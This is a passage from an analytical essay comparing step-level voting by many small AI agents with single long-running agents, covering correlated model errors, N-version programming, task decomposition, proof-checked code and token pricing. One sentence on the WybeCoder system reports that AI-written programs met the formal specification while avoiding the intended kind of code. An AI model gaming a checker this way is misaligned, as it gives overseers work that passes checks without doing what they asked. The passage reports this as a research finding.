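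The debate experiments also gave every voter the complete question. A microagent sees only what the designer or the previous step passes on, and another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments suggests what can go wrong. Each problem asks for the best of four candidates, scored on ten criteria. Five agents all see the same four criteria, which favor the wrong candidate. Each also sees two of the other six, which favor the right one. Each agent's partial view therefore points to the wrong candidate, even though the ten criteria together point to the right one.

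A single pass with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens. A vote among five agents with partial views was right 7.7% of the time, and a vote among 30 was right only 1.0% of the time. Debate raised the score to 18.2%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. The puzzle is artificial and the model small, but the result is relevant to microagents because adding votes makes the result worse when every voter lacks the same kind of information.

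When voters do have what they need, voting on each step could be a much better use of money than repeating the whole task. Suppose a job takes 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors. Sampling each step until one answer leads by two votes takes about two calls per step and gives a 98% chance of finishing without a mistake. A single agent could use the same number of calls to attempt the job twice. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is only 25%, assuming the agent never repairs its errors and a reliable test identifies a correct result.

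Suppose the single agent repairs nine in ten of its errors without extra calls. Each attempt then succeeds 82% of the time, and at least one of two attempts succeeds 97% of the time. The advantage of voting on steps almost disappears. This example counts calls rather than dollars, and a call in a long loop usually includes more input. Still, the comparison depends heavily on how often a trained agent repairs its own mistakes, which none of these studies measured on long tasks.

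### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested step-level voting by microagents on a long task against a trained agent with the same budget. Meyerson and colleagues did not allow tools in their million-step run. Pushkin and Abbé tested voting on each move of two puzzles, but compared it only with other step-by-step methods.

A decisive experiment would give both designs the same long jobs, such as moving a large program to a new database or reconciling a year of accounts. The steps should require judgment, so that neither design can replace them with a short program, but hidden tests should be able to check the finished work. Both designs would use the same model, tools, tests and dollar budget.

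The comparison would need at least four versions: a trained agent that works through the job once, the same agent run several times with tests used to select among its results, microagents with voting, and microagents without voting. Comparing the last two would separate the value of voting from the value of splitting the task. A further round could use a different model for each side within the budget, since microagents might do well with a cheaper one.

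A comparison should also test the smallest possible steps against larger ones. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), agents that planned a whole series of tool calls at once and replanned only when necessary were about as accurate as agents that planned one call at a time, and they used far fewer tokens. These were well-defined question-answering tasks, and the researchers think planning one step at a time may still be better for exploratory work.

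Whoever designs the microagents would need to use separate practice jobs and count the design work in the budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a search through 20 team designs, none of which had a real advantage. An analysis that ignored the search wrongly certified a winner 24.6% of the time. A stricter procedure reduced this to 2.0%.

The experiment would also need jobs of different lengths. If errors are independent and rarely repaired, step-level voting should have a larger lead on longer jobs. If the repeated single agent does as well even on the longest jobs, the argument for microagents would have to be based on safety rather than performance.

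Detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60% would take nearly 400 jobs per design, or fewer if every design attempts the same jobs. Opus 5.5 cost $4.08 per app when it worked alone at medium effort, so 400 jobs at that price would cost about $1,600. If each job cost ten times as much, the total would be about $16,000 per design, which an AI company or a large research group could easily afford.

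## Whether real work splits into steps with independent errors

Voting on small steps is cheap only if the task meets two conditions. First, a designer must be able to describe each step with everything a fresh model call needs to complete it. Second, on every step, the model must be likely to give the right answer and must give it more often than any wrong one, as Meyerson and colleagues also note. The Towers of Hanoi meets both conditions almost perfectly, but it is much less clear how much paid work does.

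### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model gives the right answer on some step 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%. If the program waits until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23% of the time. With a required lead of ten, it wins less than 2% of the time.

If this happens on only one step in 100,000, a million-step task contains about ten such steps. With one sample per step, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in 10,000. Requiring a lead of three votes lowers it to about one in 2.6 million, so adding votes doesn't keep the task from failing.

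For a 95% chance that a million steps include none where the model's most likely answer is wrong, such steps can occur at a rate of at most one in 20 million. Without voting, the model's overall error rate would have to be that low. Voting therefore removes random errors but leaves the limit on persistent errors just as strict. Persistent errors are much rarer, so a model may well stay within that limit on an easy task, but nobody can assume that it does.

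If none of the n steps in a pilot are bad, the true rate of bad steps could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The Hanoi pilot covered 10,000 moves, so the full puzzle could still contain up to about 300 bad moves.

Counting the steps on which two samples are both wrong gives better warning. With an error rate of one in 1,000 on every move, the full puzzle should produce about one such collision. If instead one move in 10,000 had a 50% error rate, and the rest had a rate just low enough to keep the overall rate at one in 1,000, the hard moves alone would produce about 26 collisions. The excess of collisions that Meyerson and colleagues saw before filtering out malformed and overlong answers was such a warning.

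### Different models, same mistakes

Adding a second model won't always correct an error that the first makes repeatedly, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

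Models from the same company agreed more. Errors also matched more often between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies. If this continues as models improve, voting would become less effective. Faulty answer keys could explain part of the pattern, because two good models would agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger overlap. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since weaker models' votes counted equally.

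*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. If the three are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper gives a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, who face surprises too.

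These questions are harder than a microagent's typical step, and multiple choice allows few wrong answers. Errors on small, open-ended steps may coincide less often. But Pushkin and Abbé found single moves in Checkers Jumping on which a model usually made the same mistake.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting one another and a vote among the programs decides the output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

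Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of a million random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

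The students had not copied one another, and the shared faults that the researchers first examined all involved programs from both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. Others checked for only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and people made similar mistakes on them. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if errors were independent, but not that it is useless.

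Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their errors were independent. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

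Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failed tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of this gain, which Ron and colleagues call strong evidence for the method, came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 tests. Removing that program would have lowered the single-program average to about 173 without any voting. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, and the failures that remained after voting are almost exactly what one would expect if 18 programs failed the same 419.

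### Rewording prompts and mixing models

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, or adding noise to it, but they did not test either. Rewording should help when the mistake depends on how the prompt presents the step. On the hardest Hanoi move, the model misread which end of a list was the top of a peg, and a different layout might have prevented that. Rewording is less likely to help a model that misunderstands the geometry of circles.

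Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurements of such remedies in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 models write programs for 224 contest-style problems, in five languages and with three prompting strategies. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Groups built from a single model achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompting strategy.

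Mixing models helps, but long tasks require much more independence than this. Suppose each model's most likely answer is wrong on ten steps of a million-step task. If most of the models favor the same wrong answer on even one of those steps, the vote will probably fail there. For a 95% chance of finishing, the models could share no more than about one in 200 of these errors.

### Carrying out a plan and finding one

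Each step can be stated in isolation only if a plan already exists, and in the Hanoi run the prompt supplied the plan. Meyerson and colleagues leave automatic planning to future work and ask whether some important problems have no workable division into steps, or none that anyone could find at a reasonable cost.

In the multiplication experiment, each proposed split consists of two simpler problems and a rule for combining their answers, and voters choose between the proposals. The system repeats this on each simpler problem, to a fixed depth of five. Other agents then solve the smallest problems, and voters choose among several combined answers at each level on the way back up.

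In this vote, an agent has to judge which plan is better. The program can't just count identical answers, as it did in Hanoi, because two good plans rarely match word for word. If none of the proposals is sound, voting can't produce one that is. The multiplication results were good, but there is a well-known method for splitting multiplication into smaller problems, and the model had surely seen it in training.

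*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model marks which subproblems depend on others. Each subproblem has a label, and a later one can refer to an earlier one's answer, as in "reverse the list from P-1". A scheduler runs the subproblems in a suitable order. No subproblem includes the history of the problems above it, so its description has to contain everything needed to solve it. The model sometimes got the labels wrong, which could produce an instruction to reverse a list without the list itself.

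One test of Llama 3 70B compared splitting a task with self-consistency, using a similar amount of computing, on two simple exercises. The first was to join a particular letter from each word in a list. When the prompt included worked examples of this exercise, splitting did not help on lists shorter than 20 words, but it was ahead on lists of 50. With general examples, it overtook self-consistency between 10 and 20 words. The second exercise was to replace words with their lengths and reverse the order, and there splitting moved ahead between five and seven words.

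The paper also gives a condition for splitting to be worthwhile. If the system cannot repair mistakes later, its chance of success is:

chance of success = (chance of a correct split) × (chance of a correct merge) × (chance that every piece is right)

Suppose a model splits a problem correctly 95% of the time and merges the answers correctly 90% of the time. If it solves every piece correctly, it succeeds 85.5% of the time. If it solves each piece correctly 95% of the time, its success rate falls to 70% with four pieces and 57% with eight. If the model could solve the whole problem directly 60% of the time, splitting it into four pieces would help, but splitting it into eight would not. Voting on the answer to each piece can bring the success rate closer to 85.5%, but exceeding that requires better splitting or merging.

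Both exercises are easy to program, so they provide little evidence about work that is hard to plan. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, are hard to divide. Dividing a task poorly can also hurt performance, as it did for agent teams on Minecraft crafting.

### Shared errors under a fixed budget

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, developed a theory of when many agents beat one agent with the same total budget. It covers a tree of agents answering a yes-or-no question. Each group of b agents votes and passes its result up to another vote. The theory measures how far accuracy is above chance, and each level of the tree multiplies a small advantage by:

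gain per level = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × g)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors, and γ measures how reliably messages get through. The number g is the gain from a vote among independent agents, which is 1.5 for groups of three. If the gain per level is above 1, a weak advantage grows with each level of the tree. Otherwise, it fades until the tree's answer is no better than a coin toss.

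With independent errors and perfect messages, groups of three have a gain of 1.5. If ρ is 0.5 and one message in 20 arrives with the wrong answer (γ = 0.9), the gain is about 1.13. If one in eight arrives wrong (γ = 0.75), the gain is 0.94, so adding levels makes the system worse.

A tree with a gain above 1 can still lose to a single agent that uses the same budget to think longer. Suppose the single agent's advantage over chance is proportional to its budget raised to the power β. The tree's advantage grows with the number of agents raised to the power s, where s = ln(gain) / ln(b). The tree wins only if s is larger than β and the budget is large enough. The two working trees above have s = 0.37 and s = 0.11. If β were 0.2, a large enough tree of the first kind would win, while the second kind would lose at any size.

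Liu and colleagues tested the theory only in simulations that shared its assumptions. The theory also describes agents that all answer the same question, so it has limited relevance to dividing a job into different steps. MAKER has a single level of voting, and a program counts the votes without error, but the theory's model of shared errors still applies to it. In that model, all the voters act as a single voter with probability ρ. If each voter is right 99% of the time and ρ is 0.1, even unlimited votes leave an error on one step in 1,000.

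### Checking each piece with a proof

Decomposition looks most promising when a program can check each piece. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta and several universities that writes programs together with proofs that the programs work. The system checks these proofs with Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

A model writes the program and adds statements that should stay true each time a loop repeats. The software turns these into a list of claims to prove. An automatic solver handles the routine ones, and separate agents work on the rest in parallel. Lean accepts or rejects each proof. If an agent decides its claim cannot be proved, it requests a change to the program. After the change, the system keeps the proofs that still apply.

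The system keeps earlier work, so long runs accumulate progress. With GPT-5 on Clever, a set of programming tasks, one copy of the system did better than two copies sharing the same number of calls, up to about 1,200 calls. For a single agent working in sequence, a second attempt became the better use of the budget after only 22 calls.

This does not mean that the decomposed system solved more tasks. The paper also compares it with sets of 16 single agents that used the same proof checker, on Clever and on a similar set called Verina:

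| Model | Verina, single agents | Verina, decomposed | Clever, single agents | Clever, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% | 53.8% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% | 32.8% | 34.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% | 62.1% | 57.8% |

Only Gemini 3 Pro gained from decomposition, although the decomposed system could make up to 1,024 calls per task, twice the single agents' combined limit of 512. Decomposition may be more useful for larger jobs. With Opus 4.5, the decomposed system used 357 subagents to verify heapsort, a fairly intricate sorting method, but only after people had divided heapsort into three parts and written a specification for each. The models failed without that help. Even with it, they could not fully verify quicksort or mergesort, where one of the three parts remained unproved.

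The checker also enforced only what the specification stated. Many early programs met the specification while avoiding the kind of code the team wanted. When the team added a model to reject such programs, GPT-5's success rate fell from 75.1% to 51.9%.

### Why a checker is cheaper than a vote

A vote needs the right answer to be the most common one. A reliable checker needs it to appear only once. If a call is right with probability p, the system needs 1/p calls on average, and a tempting wrong answer costs extra calls but does not ruin the task. The table compares this with voting on the million-move puzzle at a 95% target, in the worst case where all wrong answers agree:

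| Per-step success rate (p) | Calls per step with voting | Calls per step with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.1 | 1.01 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 210 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | Voting fails | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | Voting fails | 100 |

The ten steps that made the million-step task fail would need about 25 calls in total. Correct answers also no longer have to match each other, so each call can handle more steps. At p = 0.99, a call that handles 100 steps needs about 2.7 attempts, which is less work than taking 4.1 votes on every step.

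Checkers make long tasks more feasible for both decomposed and trained agents. A trained agent can run the same checker inside its own loop, as WybeCoder's single agents did, which weakens the case for very small steps. The remaining argument for splitting is that later work doesn't undo finished pieces.

Most checkers are imperfect. If p is 0.99 and a set of tests misses one wrong answer in 100, about one step in 10,000 ends with an undetected error. A 1,000-step job would be correct about 90% of the time, but a million-step job would contain about 100 errors. Someone also has to write the tests or the specification, which for much office work may be harder than doing the job.

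### How to measure how much work qualifies

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much paid work meets both conditions. To make one, researchers could collect records of finished jobs, sampled in proportion to what employers spend on them, and split each job into steps.

Researchers could test whether a step depends on its history by giving some model calls a short brief and others the full record up to that point. Experts would grade both sets of outputs without knowing which was which. If the calls with only a brief did noticeably worse, the step would depend on its history. The people writing the briefs should not have seen how the job ended, because that knowledge would lead them to include the plan in the briefs.

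To find steps where the most common answer is wrong, they could sample each step perhaps 20 times and compare the most common answer with the experts' answer. Steps on which the experts disagree need a separate count, because more votes cannot settle those disagreements. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable measure for comparing two models. It pairs every sample from one model with every sample from the other, excludes the pairs in which both are right, and calculates how often the remaining pairs share the same wrong answer. The lower this rate, the more a vote that mixes the two models could help.

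The testing required grows in proportion to the length of the job. To be confident that a 100-step job has a 95% chance of containing no wrong favorite, researchers would need to test about 5,800 steps without finding one. A 1,000-step job would require about 58,000, and a million-step job about 58 million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded that, at extreme levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Sampling could therefore show which jobs of a few hundred steps are suitable for voting. For much longer jobs, it would be more useful to measure the share of steps that a program can check.

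## What a finished task costs as models improve and prices fall

Even if a job divides cleanly into steps, dividing it has to be worth the money. A company choosing between a single agent and voting microagents would compare the full cost of a correct result, including tokens, failed attempts and checking.

### Why long loops become expensive

Doubling the number of turns in a single loop doubles both the number of times the model reads its record and the record's average length, so the total amount of text it reads grows with the square of the number of turns. A microagent's prompt stays the same length however long the job is, but a voting system reads it several times per step.

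In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the cost, even with caching.

Longer jobs use far more tokens. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the first runs on SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding tasks, averaged 27.2 million tokens. A loop that rereads its whole record each turn and adds 1,000 tokens to it would read that many in about 233 turns. If it also wrote 500 tokens per turn, the job would cost about $111 at Claude Opus 5.5's list prices without caching, and about $9 with caching. *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of rereading but not how many tokens the model processes.

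### Where the two designs cost the same

Suppose a loop's record grows by 1,000 tokens per turn, and cached text costs a tenth as much as fresh text. Averaged over the job, rereading costs as much as this many fresh tokens per turn:

rereading = 0.1 × 1,000 × (turns − 1) / 2 = 50 × (turns − 1)

With a 2,000-token prompt and three votes per step, the microagents read 6,000 tokens per step. If one step does the same work as one turn, and both designs also read the 1,000 new tokens once at full price, their input costs are equal at about 120 turns. The microagents are cheaper than the loop only on longer jobs.

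The loop spends less on output tokens than three voters do. If every call writes 500 tokens at five times the input price, the loop's output costs as much as 2,500 fresh input tokens per turn, compared with 7,500 for the voters. Including output raises the break-even point to about 220 turns.

Both figures depend on the price of cached text. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists it at 10% of the input price for most models, 5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 2.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. Microagents can also use caching, because their prompts can begin with the same instructions at every step. The last two columns of this table assume that caching covers 1,800 of the 2,000 tokens in each prompt. All the break-even points are in turns, rounded to the nearest ten:

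| Price of cached text | Input only | Input and writing | Input only, cached prompts | Input and writing, cached prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 220 | 20 | 120 |
| 5% | 240 | 440 | 40 | 240 |
| 2.5% | 480 | 880 | 60 | 460 |

When cached prompts are billed at the 10% rate, generating the answers makes up 87% of the cost of the votes. Once the prompts are cached, shortening the answers can therefore save more than shortening the prompts further.

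The loop loses its discount if it waits too long between calls. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes after each use. An agent that waits ten minutes for a test to finish must write its whole record to the cache again, at 1.25 times the input price. On Opus 5.5, rewriting a 100,000-token record costs as much as reading it from the cache 25 times. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, which costs twice the input price to write.

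### Compressing the record

In practice, an agent can summarize its record before it grows too long. Suppose the loop does this whenever the record reaches 100,000 tokens, and each summary is 10,000 tokens long. The average record then stays at about 55,000 tokens, and the total cost grows in proportion to the number of turns instead of its square. A 1,000-step job at Opus 5.5 prices ($4 per million input tokens, $0.20 cached and $20 for output) would cost:

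| Design | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop without summaries | $104 | $10 | $114 |
| Loop with summaries | $15 | $12 | $27 |
| Three votes per step | $28 | $30 | $58 |
| Three votes per step, cached prompts | $7 | $30 | $37 |

These figures exclude the surcharge for storing text in the cache, which would add about a dollar to each loop. The loop without summaries costs about twice as much as the microagents, but the loop with summaries costs less than either voting system.

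However, each summary is a handoff that may omit a detail, and the table does not include the cost of such omissions. In this example, summarizing about every 50 turns would be cheapest. If cached text cost 2.5% of the input price, the cheapest interval would be about 70 turns, so cheaper caching lets an agent keep its full record for longer.

Some evidence suggests that dividing work saves tokens in practice. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested a code-review system in which fixed rules choose what to examine and each file has its own context. The system used between a fifth and a fifteenth as many tokens as Claude Code, and scored 1.3 to 2.2 times as high on a measure that combines precision and recall. It used about as many tokens as OpenAI's Codex and scored 2.5 times as high. The savings were probably smaller in dollars than in tokens, because cached text usually costs less but counts fully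 in token totals. Reviewing a whole file is also a much larger task than a microagent's step.

### What better models do to the case for voting

The value of voting depends on how often the work would fail without it. Consider a 1,000-step job with independent errors that nothing repairs. A single pass makes one call per step. A vote that requires a lead of two makes about two calls per step, so it costs about twice as much if each call costs the same:

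| Per-step success rate (p) | Single pass succeeds | Voting succeeds | Voting pays if a failure costs more than | Average passes needed when retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.004% | 90.3% | 1.2 passes | 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 36.8% | 99.9% | 1.6 passes | 2.7 |
| 0.9999 | 90.5% | 99.999% | 10.5 passes | 1.1 |
| 0.99999 | 99.0% | Nearly 100% | 100 passes | 1.01 |

At p = 0.9999, voting costs one extra pass and removes a 9.5% chance of failure, so it pays only if a failure costs more than about 10.5 passes (1 / 0.095). If a pass costs $20, the threshold is about $210. Sending money to the wrong account could easily cost more. But if a failed job does no damage and a test detects the failure, the company only has to run it again.

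When a reliable test is available, voting is cheaper than retrying only if a single pass succeeds less than half the time. Above that rate, retrying takes fewer than two passes on average. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its own errors also moves down one row in the table, which further weakens the case for voting.

For a job of fixed length, each tenfold reduction in errors raises the amount a failure must cost before voting is worthwhile, eventually by about tenfold. But users may give better models longer jobs. A 10,000-step job at p = 0.9999 succeeds 37% of the time in a single pass, as does a 1,000-step job at p = 0.999, so voting is again worthwhile once a failure costs more than about 1.6 passes. Better models therefore make voting unnecessary for today's jobs, but it could remain worthwhile if jobs lengthen as fast as error rates fall.

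Retries may cost more in practice than the table shows. Bai and colleagues compared the 100 problems that every model failed with the 230 that every model solved. GPT-5 used slightly more tokens on the failures, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. The researchers suggest that models don't reliably detect when to stop trying.

Costs also varied between attempts at the same problem. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and spending beyond a moderate level did little to improve accuracy. The expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files. A spending limit could therefore make retries cheaper without losing many successes. Companies would have to set the limit themselves, because models' predictions of their own token use correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use and were usually too low.

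A voting system's cost should be easier to predict because the designer knows the number of steps and can estimate the number of votes from a pilot. A few difficult steps have little effect on the total, as in MAKER's Hanoi run, where one move took 18 rounds of voting.

### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that as of early 2025 the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year.

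That analysis ignored the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a slower fall in cost, very roughly 5 to 10 times per year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult math test, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After adjusting for the price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, which is equivalent to fivefold per year. Epoch AI warns that these benchmarks may overstate the ability of small models trained to imitate larger ones.

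List prices fall more slowly because each new model in a price tier is usually better than the last. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Prices for flagship models have not fallen steadily, partly because reasoning models cost more.

Hardware and software improvements could cut costs further. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

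If every price falls by the same percentage, the cost ratio between the two designs stays the same, but the difference in dollars shrinks. In the 1,000-step example, voting without cached prompts cost about $31 more than the loop with summaries. If prices fell by 80%, the difference would be about $6, which a company might accept for extra safety.

The same fall in prices would make decomposition harder to justify as a way to save money. Suppose an engineer spends 100 hours, at $120 an hour, designing a system that saves $20 per job. The system pays for itself after 600 jobs. If token prices fall to a fifth, the saving shrinks to $4 per job and the system needs 3,000 jobs to pay for itself. Work that a company repeats thousands of times could still justify the design cost, but a one-off project probably couldn't.

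### Small models are becoming cheaper faster

Prices fell unevenly in 2026. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for its smallest GPT-5.6 model, Luna, and a 20% cut for the mid-sized Terra. The price of the largest, Sol, did not change. OpenAI estimated that Luna performed about as well as the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, describes a later promotion that cut Sol's input price from $5 to $4 per million tokens.

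Anthropic made a similar change. Earlier in the autumn, Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and Haiku 4.5, then Anthropic's cheapest current model, cost $1. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer large model at $8, and *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the newer small one at $0.10. The large model's input price therefore rose from 10 times the small model's to 80 times.

OpenAI's price range has also widened. Before the July cuts, Sol's input price was five times Luna's. OpenAI's *Flagship models* now lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2, 20 times the $0.10 OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra, in a higher tier than Sol, costs $8, or 80 times as much as Luna.

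These price differences could matter more than the number of votes. One turn of a Fable 5.2 loop that reads 1,000 new tokens and writes 500 costs $0.028, not counting any rereading. A Haiku 5.5 vote with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer costs $0.00045, so about 62 votes cost as much as that one turn.

Suppose Haiku gets each step right only 70% of the time, with independent errors. MAKER's formula then gives about 30 votes per step for a 95% chance of completing a 1,000-step job. That would still cost about half as much as the Fable loop before rereading. But the lower cost wouldn't help if Haiku usually gave the same wrong answer on even a few steps.

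Some small models also cost more per token when the prompt is long. Haiku 5.5's prices are five times as high for prompts above 100,000 tokens. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6 Luna's input and 50% more for its output when the context is long. Microagents with short prompts avoid these surcharges.

By contrast, cheaper caching favors the loop when both designs use the same large model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the price of cached text with Fable 5.1, which should make long-running agents cheaper. OpenAI lowered the cached rate from 10% of the input price for GPT-6 Astra to 5% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

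A lead agent can also use cheap models, since Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for subagents that do well-defined tasks. Microagents therefore have a lasting price advantage only on work that a small model can do one step at a time but not in larger pieces.

Discounts for slow processing also help jobs with many independent parts. Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that can wait. It doesn't offer this discount on its managed agent sessions, which are interactive and keep their state between turns. A company that wants a million letters sorted could submit them as a batch, but a job whose steps depend on one another would have to wait for each batch to finish before starting the next step.

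### Are agents' hourly costs rising?

The cost of a given ability can fall even while the newest agents become more expensive to use. Ord argued that this might be happening in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for that task.

Ord used a METR chart showing how several models' time horizons grew with the amount spent per task. He found each model's lowest hourly cost, which ranged from about $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of what the models could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours.

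Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and concluded that practical use would increasingly lag behind METR's trend. He noted that the chart covered few models and that METR had estimated the OpenAI models' costs from the older o1's costs. If those estimates were too high, part of the pattern would disappear.

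A 2026 reply used METR's data on individual runs and reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the token cost of successful runs with what a person would charge for the same task. For tasks near each leading model's 50% horizon, the AI cost about 3% as much as the person, and this share showed no upward trend in newer models. Spending caps ranging from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed progress, and the horizon still doubled about every three months.

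The methods disagree mostly because they divide different quantities. Ord's chart shows the spending limit per task that a model needs to reach a given horizon. But the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the results, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. To reach a horizon of about 1.6 hours, a model may have to succeed on some four-hour tasks, and the limit must be high enough to pay for those. Ord's method then divides that limit by 1.6 hours. In the reply's data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10.

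The reply's method suits the question better because it compares the cost and human time of the same tasks. However, successful runs may be unusually cheap. Including failures raised the costs of several reasoning models but did not produce an upward trend. The reply's costs are also estimates based on total token counts, assuming equal amounts of input and output, so its evidence about the trend is stronger than its evidence for the exact figure of 3%.

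*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, gives two reasons an agent may use more compute. The task may be larger, or the agent may need more compute for each hour of human work it replaces. Only the second would make agents less competitive with people. Redwood thinks that most recent progress probably did not depend on unsustainable spending of this second kind.

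Epoch AI adds that Ord's comparison included only models that were the best available when released, so it could not show how quickly the same abilities later became cheaper. Total bills may still rise as companies use agents more. *Beyond Code Generation* cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI coding could cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028.

If tokens really cost about 3% as much as human work, a company could triple its token spending to pay for voting and still spend about 9% of what the human work would cost. The cost of failures and human checking would then matter more than the price of the votes.

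### Paying people to check the work

Suppose an attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge for the job and succeeds half the time, and checking each attempt costs another 15%. An accepted result then costs (3% + 15%) / 0.5, or 36% of the human price, and five-sixths of that is spent on checking.

Suppose that voting triples the token cost but raises the success rate to 95%. An accepted result then costs (9% + 15%) / 0.95, or about 25%. A company could pay up to about six times the original token cost and still spend less per accepted result than with the single agent. If an automatic test could check results for almost nothing, an accepted result would cost 6% with the single agent and 9.5% with voting. Voting therefore makes the most economic sense when people have to check the results, as long as it prevents errors. A more reliable single agent would bring the same benefit.

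AI systems also use tokens to check their own work. *Tokenomics* (Salim, Latendresse and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 small programming jobs in ChatDev, a system in which GPT-5 agents play roles such as programmer and reviewer. On average, code review used 59.4% of the tokens, while writing the initial code used 8.6%. Input made up 53.9% of all tokens, partly because the agents repeatedly sent each other the full code.

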